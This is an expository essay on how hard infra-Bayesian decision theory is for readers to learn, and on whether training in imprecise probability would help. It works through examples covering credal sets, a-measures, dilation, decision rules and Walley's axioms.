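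To see what this does, suppose there are 100 odd bits and two hypotheses with equal weight. Both say that the even bits are 0. One leaves the odd bits open, and the other says that they are all 1. The table gives the worst-case earnings of three plans on the odd bits:

| Plan | Odd bits may be anything | Odd bits are all 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always guess 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
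| Guess 1 until the first mistake, then take 0.4 | 39.6 | 100 | 69.8 |

The third plan risks 0.4 to find out whether the more informative hypothesis holds, and gains 60 if it does. So an infra-Bayesian agent does average, as Filan suggested, but it first finds the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages those values across hypotheses.

A Bayesian may still learn the pattern in the even bits. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* discusses a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor with a Solomonoff prior, which includes all computable sequences and favours those that short programs can produce. They proved that if every even bit is the same, the predictor's probability for that value on the even bits approaches one, even if the odd bits follow a pattern that no computer could generate. They left open what happens if the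 even bits are random with a fixed bias. According to the post, showing that an agent learns such patterns should not take a hard theorem, since people learn that a stove burns without having a theory of everything else. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the pattern itself as a hypothesis.

A course in imprecise probability would have given Filan half of the answer. The field starts from the difference between a set of distributions and an average over it, and the bet above requires only lower expectations. The other half explains why an agent's own limits should leave it with such a set, and it comes from the theory of learning and computation. Kosoy explained both halves in a few minutes, so a whole course would have taken longer than necessary to get past this obstacle.

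### Keep a set, discard the impossible, take the minimum

Another reader commented under a 28-page guide to the theory that they had given up on several explanations of infra-Bayesianism. They knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, and had got lost in topology soon after the definition of an open set. They were tempted to think of the theory as keeping a convex set of distributions, eliminating any that turn out to be impossible, and choosing by the lowest expected value among the rest. They suspected this was wrong, in the way it is wrong to say a quantum computer tries all answers at once, but could not say why.

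The summary is correct for an agent that makes a single choice and never learns anything. For an agent that learns, the problem is the phrase "eliminating any that turn out to be impossible". Suppose a coin has a fixed probability of heads somewhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and a ticket pays 100 if the next toss is heads. Every series of tosses is possible under each of these probabilities, so after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, an agent that only eliminates the impossible ones has eliminated none and still values the next ticket at 30.

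The summary also leaves out the prior over sets. Suppose the two equally weighted hypotheses from earlier, 0.3 to 0.45 and 0.6 to 0.8, describe the chance of heads. The agent watches 1,000 tosses and can then buy a ticket for each of the next 1,000, for 50 each. One plan is to buy every ticket if more than 525 of the first 1,000 tosses were heads, and none otherwise.

- Under the first hypothesis, the expected number of heads is at most 450, and the chance of seeing more than 525 is about one in a million. The plan loses almost nothing.
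- Under the second, the expected number is at least 600, so the agent almost always buys. Each ticket is worth at least 10 more than it costs, and the plan earns about 10,000.

The average is about 5,000. Never buying is worth 0, and buying regardless is worth −5,000, because the tickets could lose 20,000 under the first hypothesis. A better summary of infra-Bayesianism is therefore to keep a weighted list of convex sets and choose the complete plan whose worst cases have the highest weighted average. This requires no topology. An agent that revises its beliefs as it goes along, instead of planning everything in advance, must also keep the scale and constant of each a-measure.

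For the constant, the missing idea comes from decision theory. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) described the main hurdle as seeing how an agent could do badly by taking the best action at every step. The example of Parfit's hitchhiker finally made it clear. A driver who is good at reading people finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift in return for payment in town. A hitchhiker who always takes the best action available would keep the money after reaching town. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves the hitchhiker in the desert.

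The scale also causes confusion. The earlier pair of distributions gave the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and the newsletter writer noticed that scaling the second one down makes it more likely to be the worst case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first distribution contributes up to 0.5 and the second at most 0.01, so the second nearly always determines the minimum, although it predicted the observation badly. Adding the constants corrects this. If the agent would have earned 0.6 without the observation under either distribution, the constants are 0.3 and 0.594. The first distribution then gives a value between 0.3 and 0.8 and the second a value between 0.594 and 0.604, so the choice between options depends mostly on the first.

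A larger constant makes a hypothesis less likely to be the worst case, so the agent pays less attention to it. The introduction with pictures drew the constant as extra height on a curve of probabilities, described the worse predictor's curve as "taking off", and wrongly concluded that the update takes such hypotheses more seriously in case of disaster. It assumed a reward of 1 on the branch that did not happen. With that reward and the same two probabilities, the values would run from 0.5 to 1 under the better predictor and from 0.99 to 1 under the worse one, which would then have almost no influence.

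Practice with lower expectations might well have prevented this mistake, because it breaks the habit of assuming that more weight means more influence. But a course in imprecise probability could have made things worse for the reader with the three-part summary, who already believed something close to the field's standard rule of conditioning each distribution separately.

The basic idea of imprecise probability does not seem to have been the problem. Someone in the same discussion, explaining the theory to others who found it too mathematical, took one paragraph to describe a person who would bet on rain at 9 to 1 and against rain at 1 to 3, but would refuse any bet in between. The first bet makes sense if the probability of rain is at least 10%, and the second if it is at most 25%. The probabilities between those limits form a credal set, and the example connects it to betting correctly.

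### The worst case of what?

Several readers accepted the sets but misunderstood the minimum. One asked why, in the example with the environments COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the agent considers the worst environment instead of the worst outcome. For the policy of always saying "tails", the worst outcome is a reward of 0, which happens in COPY when the coin lands heads. But each of the four policies can get 0, so a rule based on the worst outcome could not choose between them. Anyone who has computed a few lower expectations would know that maximin compares worst expected values, and that the coin's own randomness is still averaged in the usual way.

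Appel and Kosoy use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst case. One reader took the name too literally and reasoned that if Murphy uses the world's resources against the agent, the agent should destroy resources so that Murphy can't use them. The theory's developers replied that "Murphy" is only a name for the minimum in a formula, and urged the reader to write the formula out.

Suppose that under one hypothesis, more available energy makes worse outcomes possible, and under another the world behaves normally. Burning all the energy is worth 0.3 under both. Leaving it alone is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. If the first has a weight of 5%, leaving the energy alone is worth 0.95, compared with 0.3 for burning it. The agent would burn it only if the first hypothesis had a weight above 70%. A hypothesis under which disaster strikes whatever the agent does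 has no effect on the choice, because it lowers the value of every option by the same amount.

A course in imprecise probability would present the minimum without reference to an adversary, which would prevent the first part of this mistake. It might not teach the reader to put a prior over several credal sets, which keeps the agent's most pessimistic hypothesis from determining its decisions.

The newsletter writer asked why the agent should plan for the worst case when reasoning from the best case might solve the same puzzles. Kosoy uses the worst case because she wants guarantees. If the hypotheses are learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, a patient agent can eventually earn at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee. The newsletter's draft also credited infra-Bayesianism with working out how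 to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty, and the writer had to be told that economists and others had done this before. This is the clearest case of an error that a little reading in the older field would have prevented.

But the newsletter writer had another question that the older field does not answer. A credal set can be read as a claim about the world, namely that the true distribution lies inside it. What fact about the world would make a set of a-measures the right one? The difference shows up in how an agent bets. If its money is all it cares about and its beliefs form a credal set, then when someone offers a single bet at fixed odds, staking either everything or nothing is always optimal. Now take the function min(x + 0.5, y), which gave the agent's values after the coin landed heads. Let the agent have 0.5 and stake an amount b, at even odds, on the case that pays y. Its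 value is

$$\min\big((0.5-b)+0.5,\ 0.5+b\big)=\min(1-b,\ 0.5+b)$$

The value is highest at b = 0.25, where it equals 0.75. Staking nothing and staking everything are each worth 0.5. Kosoy's side suggested treating such an object as a fuzzy property of the true distribution, with a guarantee whose strength depends on how well the distribution fits. The newsletter writer agreed about the mathematics but was still confused about what it meant, and knowing more about credal sets would probably not have settled the matter.

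### What a partial hypothesis guarantees

The mathematician was trained in pure mathematics and chose infra-Bayesianism because it looked like the part of alignment research closest to that training. After three months of studying it during a three-and-a-half-month fellowship, the mathematician still did not claim to understand it in detail. The posts contained many definitions but rather few results about how an infra-Bayesian agent behaves. Because they opened with large problems and then presented many formulas, the mathematician had assumed that the formulas solved most of those problems.

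The same reader wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* to establish what the theory does guarantee when none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes the world. In one of its examples, the observations are 1 at square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and 0 elsewhere. The learner has a strange flaw that makes it play a bad action for as long as it sees exactly this sequence.

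An ordinary learner can have this flaw and still have very low expected regret under its own hypotheses. If those hypotheses are random processes with finitely many hidden states, they all assign extremely low probability to a long run of the square-free sequence, so the flaw adds almost nothing to that regret. But the real world might produce the sequence, and the learner would then play the bad action forever.

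An infra-Bayesian learner can have the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the rest may be anything. If the learner loses 3 for each 1 it observes and another 1 for each turn it takes the bad action, the worst-case loss under this hypothesis without the flaw is 2 per turn, because two thirds of all positions are multiples of neither 4 nor 9. About 61% of positions are square-free, so on the square-free sequence a learner with the flaw loses 1.82 per turn from the observations and 1 from the bad action, or 2.82 in all. The flaw therefore causes a regret of at least 0.82 per turn. A learner with low regret under this hypothesis cannot have the flaw, even though the hypothesis describes the real sequence only in part.

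The hypothesis still has to describe enough of the environment. If it allows any bit to be anything, the worst case is a 1 every time. That means a loss of 3 per turn with or without the flaw, so low regret would not rule the flaw out. The post makes fun of this with an agent that knows that the stove burns and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it cannot explain so much good luck, and it might as well touch the stove. One could add hypotheses that limit how bad things are on average, but a limit over a fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole lifetime can take half that lifetime to test, so the agent can no longer be sure of learning which hypothesis is true.

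All of this is about regret, and an imprecise-probability course would have contributed only the definition of a credal set. The mathematician learned the classical theory mainly from *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári on learning from repeated choices. The mathematician's advice to newcomers, which also doesn't involve Walley, was to spend some time working on the original problems in their own way before starting on the formalism.

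### Topology, measure theory and notation

adamShimi understood the motivation for the theory but had to go back and forth between "twenty Wikipedia pages" to follow the measure theory and functional analysis, and even then found the abstractions hard to keep up with. The original posts allow infinitely many outcomes, since an agent may live for ever, and this is why they need infinite-dimensional spaces.

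The remedy was to consider only histories up to some fixed length, so that there are finitely many outcomes. With n outcomes, an a-measure is a list of n + 1 nonnegative numbers, the last of which is the constant. To value an option, one adds a 1 to the end of its list of payoffs, multiplies that list entry by entry with each a-measure in the set, and sums the products. The lowest total is the option's value. For example, if the coin has landed heads and the agent would have said "tails" on tails, COPY becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5) and REVERSE HEADS becomes (0, 0.5, 0.25). Saying "tails" pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, which gives the list (0, 1, 1). The totals are 0.5 and 0.75, so the value is 0.5, the same as before.

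Appel also gave adamShimi a picture for the case of a single outcome, in which each a-measure is a straight line with the scale as its slope and the constant as its height at zero. The agent's value for any payoff is the height of the lowest line at that point. The lowest parts of several lines form a curve that bends downwards, which is what Kosoy means when she defines an infradistribution as a concave function.

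The 28-page guide shows how easily measure theory can get in the way. Its author's test of readiness was whether readers knew why one cannot sensibly assign a size to every subset of an interval. Asked to explain, the author divided the interval into groups of numbers that differ from one another by fractions, and argued that no size would work for the groups. Readers questioned this because there are uncountably many groups, and sizes need only add up over countable collections. The author admitted they had probably mixed up two proofs. The standard proof picks one number from each group and shifts the resulting set by every fraction, wrapping round at the end of the interval. This produces countably many copies of equal size that fill the interval exactly. The interval would then have size zero if each copy did, and infinite size otherwise. The problem doesn't arise when there are finitely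 many outcomes.

A course in imprecise probability could help here if it worked mainly with finite sets, because students would get used to treating beliefs as points and regions in ordinary space. A course in linear algebra would do much the same. Neither would prepare a reader for the infinite case, for which the guide reasonably lists some topology, linear algebra and a little measure theory as requirements.

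Notation was a separate problem. The guide lists it first among the barriers to understanding and calls the original notation unclear, unintuitive or missing. It even treats not knowing the original posts well as an advantage. Simplifying did not always help. The introduction with pictures left out most of the definitions, and one reader came away more confused, unable to tell what the space X was or how the function g related to anything else. In the update rule, g is the reward the agent would have received if the observation had not occurred. The introduction's author had described it as how much one cares about things that have become unlikely, which makes it sound like an attitude towards risk.

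Filan had a similar problem with "sa-measures", which are a-measures that may contain negative parts if the constant is large enough to offset them. The posts add a cone of these to every set, and Filan asked whether the smallest elements in the cone were the convex sets that Kosoy had been describing. Kosoy replied that she had been describing only the crisp case, and that the cone is a technicality. Adding it never changes a minimum, because everything it adds has at least as high a value as something already in the set. With the cone added, sets that lead to the same decisions have the same standard form, which is useful in proofs but otherwise distracting.

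The original posts now carry a warning that their notation is obsolete, and later work has renamed some of the main objects. For instance, a "belief function" in the posts is now called a "law". A reader who had first learned Walley's terms, such as "gambles" and "previsions", would have had one more set to translate.

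## Readers who came by way of imprecise probability

No specialist in imprecise probability seems to have published an account of learning infra-Bayesianism, or gone on to work on it. Such an account would be the most direct evidence on whether knowing imprecise probability helps, and without one nobody can say how much time that knowledge saves. The closest cases are a person who used imprecise probability to explain infra-Bayesianism in an online thread, a writer who understood credal sets but not yet infradistributions, and two essayists who mention infra-Bayesianism in passing.

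### An explanation that starts from sets

In March 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski advertised, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, for a mathematician who could explain infra-Bayesianism better than the original posts did. Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and reviewed the notes more than once, but still could not apply the concepts with confidence. Demski asked for topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, with reinforcement learning as a bonus, but did not ask for imprecise probability. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) passed the advertisement on to an online community of category theorists.

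One person who replied had given up after four posts. This reader had looked for a textbook or a conference talk by searching for videos on "inframeasure theory", and found none. The reader concluded that the posts were original research, explained more or less for the first time, and predicted that general understanding would take decades, as it had with Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. The reader was partly right, since the mathematics of a-measures was new. But if the reader had known the name of the older field, a search for "imprecise probability" would have led to Walley's 1991 book and to a society that was already twenty years old.

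The reader also guessed that an inframeasure might be an ordinary Bayesian model whose possibilities are themselves Bayesian agents with incompatible priors, so that "you can update on your updates". But a prior over such agents averages out to a single distribution, which leads back to ordinary Bayesian choices.

Another participant replied that "imprecise Bayesians" keep a set of distributions and usually reason from the worst case, and that infra-Bayesianism generalizes these sets to get a good update rule. The usual reason for using sets, the participant said, is that the truth only has to lie inside one of them, but that set should contain few enough other distributions for the guarantee to be useful. An agent can therefore have guarantees even in a world that no computer could simulate, as long as a computer can describe some of the world's regularities.

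This replaced the reader's average with a minimum and explained why, in a few short paragraphs without measure theory. But the participant had forgotten why an agent can't just update every distribution in the set. In that exchange, Kosoy named dynamic consistency as the reason, pointed to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and doubted that the guarantees had depended on it. So the participant seems to have known the basics of imprecise probability better than its literature on updating.

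Somebody else in the thread then asked whether beta distributions, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1, were infradistributions. A single beta distribution is one, because a set with one member is a credal set. The whole family is not a credal set, because it isn't convex. The average of a beta distribution that peaks at 0.1 and another that peaks at 0.9 has two peaks between 0 and 1, and no beta distribution has that shape. Adding all the averages and the boundary gives every distribution on the interval, because a beta distribution can be concentrated as closely as we like around any point, and averages of such narrow distributions can approximate any distribution. The resulting set represents complete ignorance, so the lower expectation of any continuous payoff is its lowest value. An hour of exercises on credal sets would probably have answered this question.

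### Dilation, a puzzle the older field already had

Someone who had studied imprecise probability in more depth would have known an example of the forgotten reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle by Roger White in which you know nothing about a proposition. A friend who knows whether it is true writes the proposition on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the marks that distinguish heads from tails and tosses the coin.

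Before the toss, heads had a probability of one half. If the coin lands with the proposition face up, it has landed heads exactly if the proposition is true, so after you condition each distribution in your set, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the negation lands face up. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

Dilation can make a maximin agent do worse by looking at the coin. If a ticket that pays 1 on heads goes on sale for 0.4 after the toss, a plan to buy it whatever the coin shows has an expected profit of 0.1, however likely the proposition is. But once the agent has seen the coin and conditioned each distribution, the lower expectation of buying is −0.4, so the agent refuses whichever side is up.

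An a-measure prevents this because its constant records the profit the agent would have made with the other side up. Let q be the probability that the proposition is true. With the proposition face up, buying has a total value of

$$0.5(q-0.4)+0.5(1-q-0.4)=0.1$$

for every q. If the agent refuses, only the second term remains, and that falls to −0.2 when q is 1. The agent therefore buys, as it had planned.

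A specialist would recognise the problem but might not think it calls for a new rule. In *Comment*, a reply to a paper on the anomalies that can arise when people update sets of probabilities, Wheeler (2021) held that the theory of lower previsions avoids all of them except dilation. Wheeler also held that the field's traditional trouble is that its inferences are too complicated rather than unsettling. The theory's standards are coherence and avoiding sure loss. Keeping to an earlier plan is a further demand, and a reader who had absorbed those standards might need some persuading to accept it.

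Wheeler also credited recent progress to treating sets of probabilities as secondary, to be derived or discarded as needed. Kosoy similarly prefers to define an infradistribution by the values it assigns rather than by a set of a-measures. This definition may therefore seem more natural to a student of lower previsions than to someone who has worked only with sets.

### Credal sets as prices

In September 2022 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote a short note, *Imprecise Probability I*, which treats the lowest and highest probability of an event as two prices. Suppose event A has a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, and a ticket pays 1 if A happens. A maximin agent with no other bets will buy the ticket for 0.3 or less and sell it for 0.45 or more. In a market, 0.3 would be the agent's bid price, 0.45 would be its ask price, and the gap between them would be the spread.

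Gietelink Oldenziel took the spread as a sign of how adversarial a situation is. For example, spreads on a company's shares widen around its earnings calls, when dealers expect to meet traders who know something they don't. Another example in the note is that people seem to give earlier dates when asked how many years it will take for an event to reach a 50% chance than when asked for its chance within a given number of years. Suppose a person takes two forecasts seriously, one that gives the event a 50% chance within ten years and one that gives it 10%. The person answers the first question with the earliest date in either forecast, ten years, and answers the second, about the chance within ten years, with the lowest probability, 10%. Gietelink Oldenziel offered this only as a possible explanation, and it still needs a reason why people would answer the two questions from opposite ends of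 the set.

An ordinary prior can also produce a spread, however, so a spread doesn't prove that the dealer has a credal set. Suppose a dealer gives A a probability of exactly 0.5, one customer in five knows whether A will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. If A is going to happen, 60% of customers want to buy, and if it isn't, 40% do. The dealer should raise the probability of A to 0.6 when a customer asks to buy, and lower it to 0.4 when one asks to sell. To break even, the dealer has to charge 0.6 and pay 0.4, which is a wider spread than the one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Al-Najjar and Weinstein about experiments in which people prefer bets with known odds. They argue that the subjects may be assuming that whoever offers a bet can manipulate it, and that a Bayesian model can represent this suspicion.

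Gietelink Oldenziel added that infradistributions generalize credal sets "in a way that I do not fully understand yet". Betting prices can partly explain how. With a credal set, an agent that starts with no bets will pay the same price per ticket for one ticket or a hundred. With an infradistribution, the price per ticket may depend on the quantity, as it does in a market where each offer covers a limited number of shares.

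In the earlier coin example, the agent's value after seeing heads was min(x + 0.5, y), where x is its reward in the COPY environment and y is its reward in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose this agent would otherwise get nothing in either environment, and someone offers it tickets that pay 1 each in REVERSE HEADS and nothing in COPY. The table compares the most it would pay for these tickets with the most an agent with a credal set would pay for tickets on A.

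| Number of tickets | Credal set, lower probability 0.3 | Infradistribution after heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The second agent pays full face value for the first half ticket. REVERSE HEADS is its worst case, so anything it gains there raises the minimum by the same amount. Beyond half a ticket, COPY becomes the worst case, and more tickets don't raise the minimum. The agent would also want 1 per ticket to sell, so for small trades its buying and selling prices are equal and there is no spread. It still has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, but someone who had learned to measure that uncertainty by the spread would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

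### Permitted choices and required choices

Suppose the ticket on A costs 0.4, which lies between the agent's two prices, and the agent may buy it, sell it or abstain. The expected values at the two ends of the credal set are:

| Option | If A has probability 0.3 | If A has probability 0.45 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Sell | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

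According to much of the literature on imprecise probability, the agent may do any of these. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) recommends starting with maximality, a rule that Walley favoured. Under maximality, an agent strictly prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, and it may choose any option unless it strictly prefers another to it. Buying has a higher expected value than abstaining at 0.45 and a lower one at 0.3. The ranking of each other pair also depends on the distribution, so all three options are permissible.

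Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Buying is best when the probability of A is above 0.4, and selling is best when it is below. Abstaining is also permissible, but only because all three options have an expected value of 0 when the probability is exactly 0.4.

Maximin requires the agent to abstain. If the agent cannot abstain, maximin requires it to sell, because −0.05 is better than −0.1, whereas the other two rules would allow either trade.

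Maximin can require a choice that Levi's rule, E-admissibility, forbids. Suppose that abstaining costs 0.01. Whatever the probability of A, either buying or selling has an expected value of at least 0, so paying the fee is never the best option and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality still allows it, because neither trade beats it at both ends of the set. A maximin agent pays the fee, since losing 0.01 for certain is better than the worst-case expected value of either trade. All three rules would reject the fee if the agent could choose between buying and selling by tossing a private coin, which would give an expected value of 0 whatever the probability of A. But the agents in Appel and Kosoy's posts have no private coin. A reader who came from Levi's work could easily take the payment for a mistake in the theory.

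A subtler misunderstanding is to confuse being undecided between two options with being indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two. If you are indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes you prefer it, but if you are undecided, it may not. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who thinks the probability that pausing AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe lies between 0.45 and 0.65. If an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, that is slightly more evidence for a pause, but the person can reasonably remain undecided.

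An infra-Bayesian agent is never undecided in this way. Suppose it must either buy the ticket on A for 0.35 or sell one for 0.4. Both options have a lower expectation of −0.05, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the buying price falls to 0.34, it has to buy. Under maximality both options would still be permissible, because selling is still better if the probability of A is 0.3.

The agent's hypotheses leave some probabilities open, but every policy still receives a single value, and the agent picks a policy with the highest one. Infra-Bayesianism therefore leaves the decision open only when there is an exact tie. When the agent abstains at a price of 0.4, it does so because 0 is the largest number in the last column of the table, not because it is suspending judgement. A reader used to permissive rules might assume that Knightian uncertainty leaves the decision open and look for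 something else to settle it. DiGiovanni suggests doing this when maximality permits several options, for instance by turning to moral considerations other than total welfare.

Sequences of choices cause further trouble. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, you will be offered two bets in succession on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected value between −10 and 15, so a permissive rule applied to one bet at a time allows you to refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Philosophers still disagree about whether this counts against imprecise probability.

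Maximin applied to one bet at a time would be worse, because it would require you to refuse both. But an infra-Bayesian agent that knows both offers are coming compares complete policies. Accepting both is worth 5, refusing both is worth 0 and accepting only one is worth −10, so it accepts both. Someone who had met maximin only as a rule for single decisions would expect the agent to refuse both.

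### What writers on imprecise probability have made of the newer theory

*Compositional imprecise probability* (Lynch, 2024) treats "infrabayesianism" and "imprecise probability" as two names for the same idea. Lynch imagines someone in 1903 wondering whether a heavier-than-air machine will fly by the end of the year. This person's set of probabilities includes 0%, in case the necessary technology is a century away, and 10%, in case it isn't. Lynch calls such a set an "infraprior". In Kosoy's theory it would be a single hypothesis, so a reader who relied on Lynch's description would not learn about the prior over such sets or the a-measures.

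Lynch asks how to combine two credal sets, which matters for any hypothesis about more than one event. One way is to pair every distribution in the first set with every distribution in the second and treat the two events as independent. Another is to allow any joint distribution whose marginals belong to the two sets. For example, suppose a ticket pays 1 if two fair coins both land heads. Its lower expectation is 0.25 if the coins are independent, but 0 if any dependence is allowed, because the coins might always land on opposite sides. Someone with a background in imprecise probability would be more likely to ask which method a hypothesis uses.

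DiGiovanni knows the philosophical literature on imprecise probability well but mentions infra-Bayesianism only once in the essay, to set it aside. DiGiovanni explains that the essay claims more than that agents should avoid precise probabilities when their environment is more complex than they are. One reader objected that this reason alone would cover almost every case, since nearly every environment is more complex than the agent inside it. DiGiovanni agreed that the problem is widespread but, while admitting a limited understanding of how infra-Bayesianism works, replied that it offers little guidance on when conflicting evidence should leave a person undecided. DiGiovanni also doubted that most infra-Bayesians would suspend judgement about the AI pause.

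That seems a fair description of the difference between the two projects. DiGiovanni asks what a person has reason to believe, while Kosoy studies what a learning agent can guarantee. A newcomer who spends months on DiGiovanni's question will learn a good deal about why probabilities might be imprecise but little about regret.

Another reader of DiGiovanni's essay thought infra-Bayesianism might resemble work by Halpern and Leung. Halpern and Leung attach a weight to every distribution in a set and lower the weights of distributions that predicted the evidence badly. The agent then multiplies its expected regret under each distribution by the weight and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The weight resembles the scale of an a-measure, but it multiplies regret instead of reward, so a distribution with a small weight matters less instead of becoming the likely worst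 case.

Halpern and Leung's weights resemble the scale of an a-measure, but they have no counterpart to its constant, which would be new to a reader who knows only the weights. COPY and REVERSE HEADS predicted heads equally well, so equal weights stay equal after the toss, and the agent is as indifferent between saying "heads" and "tails" as if it had conditioned each environment.

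## A first course in imprecise probability compared with what infra-Bayesianism uses

Someone who decides to study imprecise probability first will probably take a course, and a course covers what its own field needs. Quaeghebeur's foundations day at the SIPTA school in Munich, on 27 July 2026, is a good sample because it assumes very little and belongs to the field's own school. The timetable has 5 hours and 25 minutes of teaching. After a 20-minute introduction, it divides as follows:

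| Topic | Minutes | Use in infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| Classical probability | 35 | Unchanged |
| Interpretations of probability | 20 | Not used |
| Limitations of probability | 35 | Altered: the reason for using sets is different |
| Probability intervals | 30 | Only as a special case of credal sets |
| Credal sets | 50 | Unchanged as objects, altered in their role |
| Acceptability and desirability | 50 | Not used |
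| Interval expectation and probability | 85 | Altered: weaker axioms, and values instead of prices |

Decision-making comes two days later, so a student could finish the day without having met maximin.

The day's first example is about missing information. A cheap test cannot tell blood group A from group B. In a sample of eight people, five are A or B, one is AB and two are O. One treatment has an effectiveness of 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.7 for AB and 0.1 for O. Another has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Each treatment's average effectiveness ranges from 0.425 to 0.4875, depending on how many of the five are A. Both have the same worst case, so a maximin agent would be indifferent. An expensive test shows that three of the five are A, so the second treatment is slightly better, at 0.4625 against 0.45.

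Infra-Bayesianism uses the same calculation for a different reason. In this example, the missing fact is small, and a better test would supply it. Kosoy's agent leaves probabilities open because the world is too big for it to model, and no test would change that. A student would therefore finish the day able to compute with sets but not knowing why Kosoy needs them.

The 50 minutes on credal sets are the most useful part. Quaeghebeur allows any non-empty set of distributions to count as a credal set, whereas infra-Bayesianism requires the set to be closed and convex, but the difference doesn't affect lower expectations. The main skill is finding a lower expectation by checking only the corners of the set. For example, suppose a distribution gives blood groups A, B and O probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Mixing it with every possible distribution, with a weight of 2/3 on the original and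 1/3 on the other, produces a triangle with corners (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). A bet that wins 1 for A and loses 1 for O has expected values of 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at these corners, so its lower expectation is −1/2.

There is a quicker way to get this number. The original distribution values the bet at −1/4, and the worst outcome is −1, so the lower expectation is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-1)=-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

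An infra-Bayesian would read this sum as a prior that gives weight 2/3 to a hypothesis containing a single distribution and weight 1/3 to a hypothesis that allows any distribution. Quaeghebeur presents the whole triangle as one state of belief, and this difference matters a good deal for learning.

The session on acceptability represents someone's beliefs as a list of the bets they would accept. The list must include every bet that cannot lose and exclude every bet that is sure to lose. It must also include every positive multiple of a bet on the list and the sum of any two bets on it. Appel and Kosoy do not use such lists, and one can follow their theory without them. But Quaeghebeur's extra slides mention a variant that drops the rules about multiples and sums and requires instead that an average of two acceptable bets be acceptable. Infradistributions behave like this. In the example with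 COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the function min(x + 0.5, y) gave the agent's values after the coin landed heads. Under this function, a bet that loses 0.4 in COPY and wins 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS has a value of 0.1, so the agent accepts it. At ten times the stakes, the value is −3.5, so the agent refuses.

### Walley's axioms and the conditions on an infradistribution

The longest topic of the day is the one where the two theories differ most in their mathematics. Let f and g be payoffs, each of which assigns a number to every outcome. If one may add payoffs together and multiply them freely, Quaeghebeur needs only three axioms for a coherent lower prevision, which is Walley's term for one whose prices fit together:

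- Boundedness: $\underline{E}(f)\ge\min f$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\underline{E}(\lambda f)=\lambda\,\underline{E}(f)$ for every λ > 0.
- Super-linearity: $\underline{E}(f+g)\ge\underline{E}(f)+\underline{E}(g)$.

An infradistribution also gives each payoff a value, h(f). With finitely many outcomes, its conditions are:

- Monotone: if f is at least g for every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
- Concave: $h(pf+(1-p)g)\ge p\,h(f)+(1-p)\,h(g)$ for p between 0 and 1.
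- Normalized: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for payoffs that are the same whatever happens.
- Continuous: changing the payoffs a little changes the value by at most some fixed multiple of the largest change.

Every coherent lower prevision meets these conditions. If f is at least g everywhere, then f − g is never negative, so super-linearity and boundedness make f worth at least as much as g. Concavity follows from super-linearity and homogeneity. Walley's axioms also imply that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the value. This gives normalization. It also means that the value cannot change by more than the largest change in a payoff, so continuity follows.

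The converse does not hold. An infradistribution is a coherent lower prevision only if it also satisfies

$$h(c+af)=c+a\,h(f)$$

for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. This is the definition of a crisp infradistribution. Setting c to 0 gives homogeneity. Super-linearity then follows from concavity, because h(f + g) is twice the value of the average of f and g, and that is at least h(f) + h(g). Boundedness follows because f is never less than its own minimum, and a constant payoff is worth exactly itself.

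Four functions of two payoffs, x and y, show how these axioms can fail. All four are infradistributions because they are monotone, concave, normalized and continuous.

| Function | Bounded | Homogeneous | Super-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, y) | yes | yes | yes |
| min(x + 0.5, y) | yes | no | no |
| min(x, 2y) | no | yes | yes |
| min(0.5x + 0.5, y) | no | no | no |

Only the first is crisp, and it represents complete ignorance about which of two outcomes will happen. The second is the function from the coin example.

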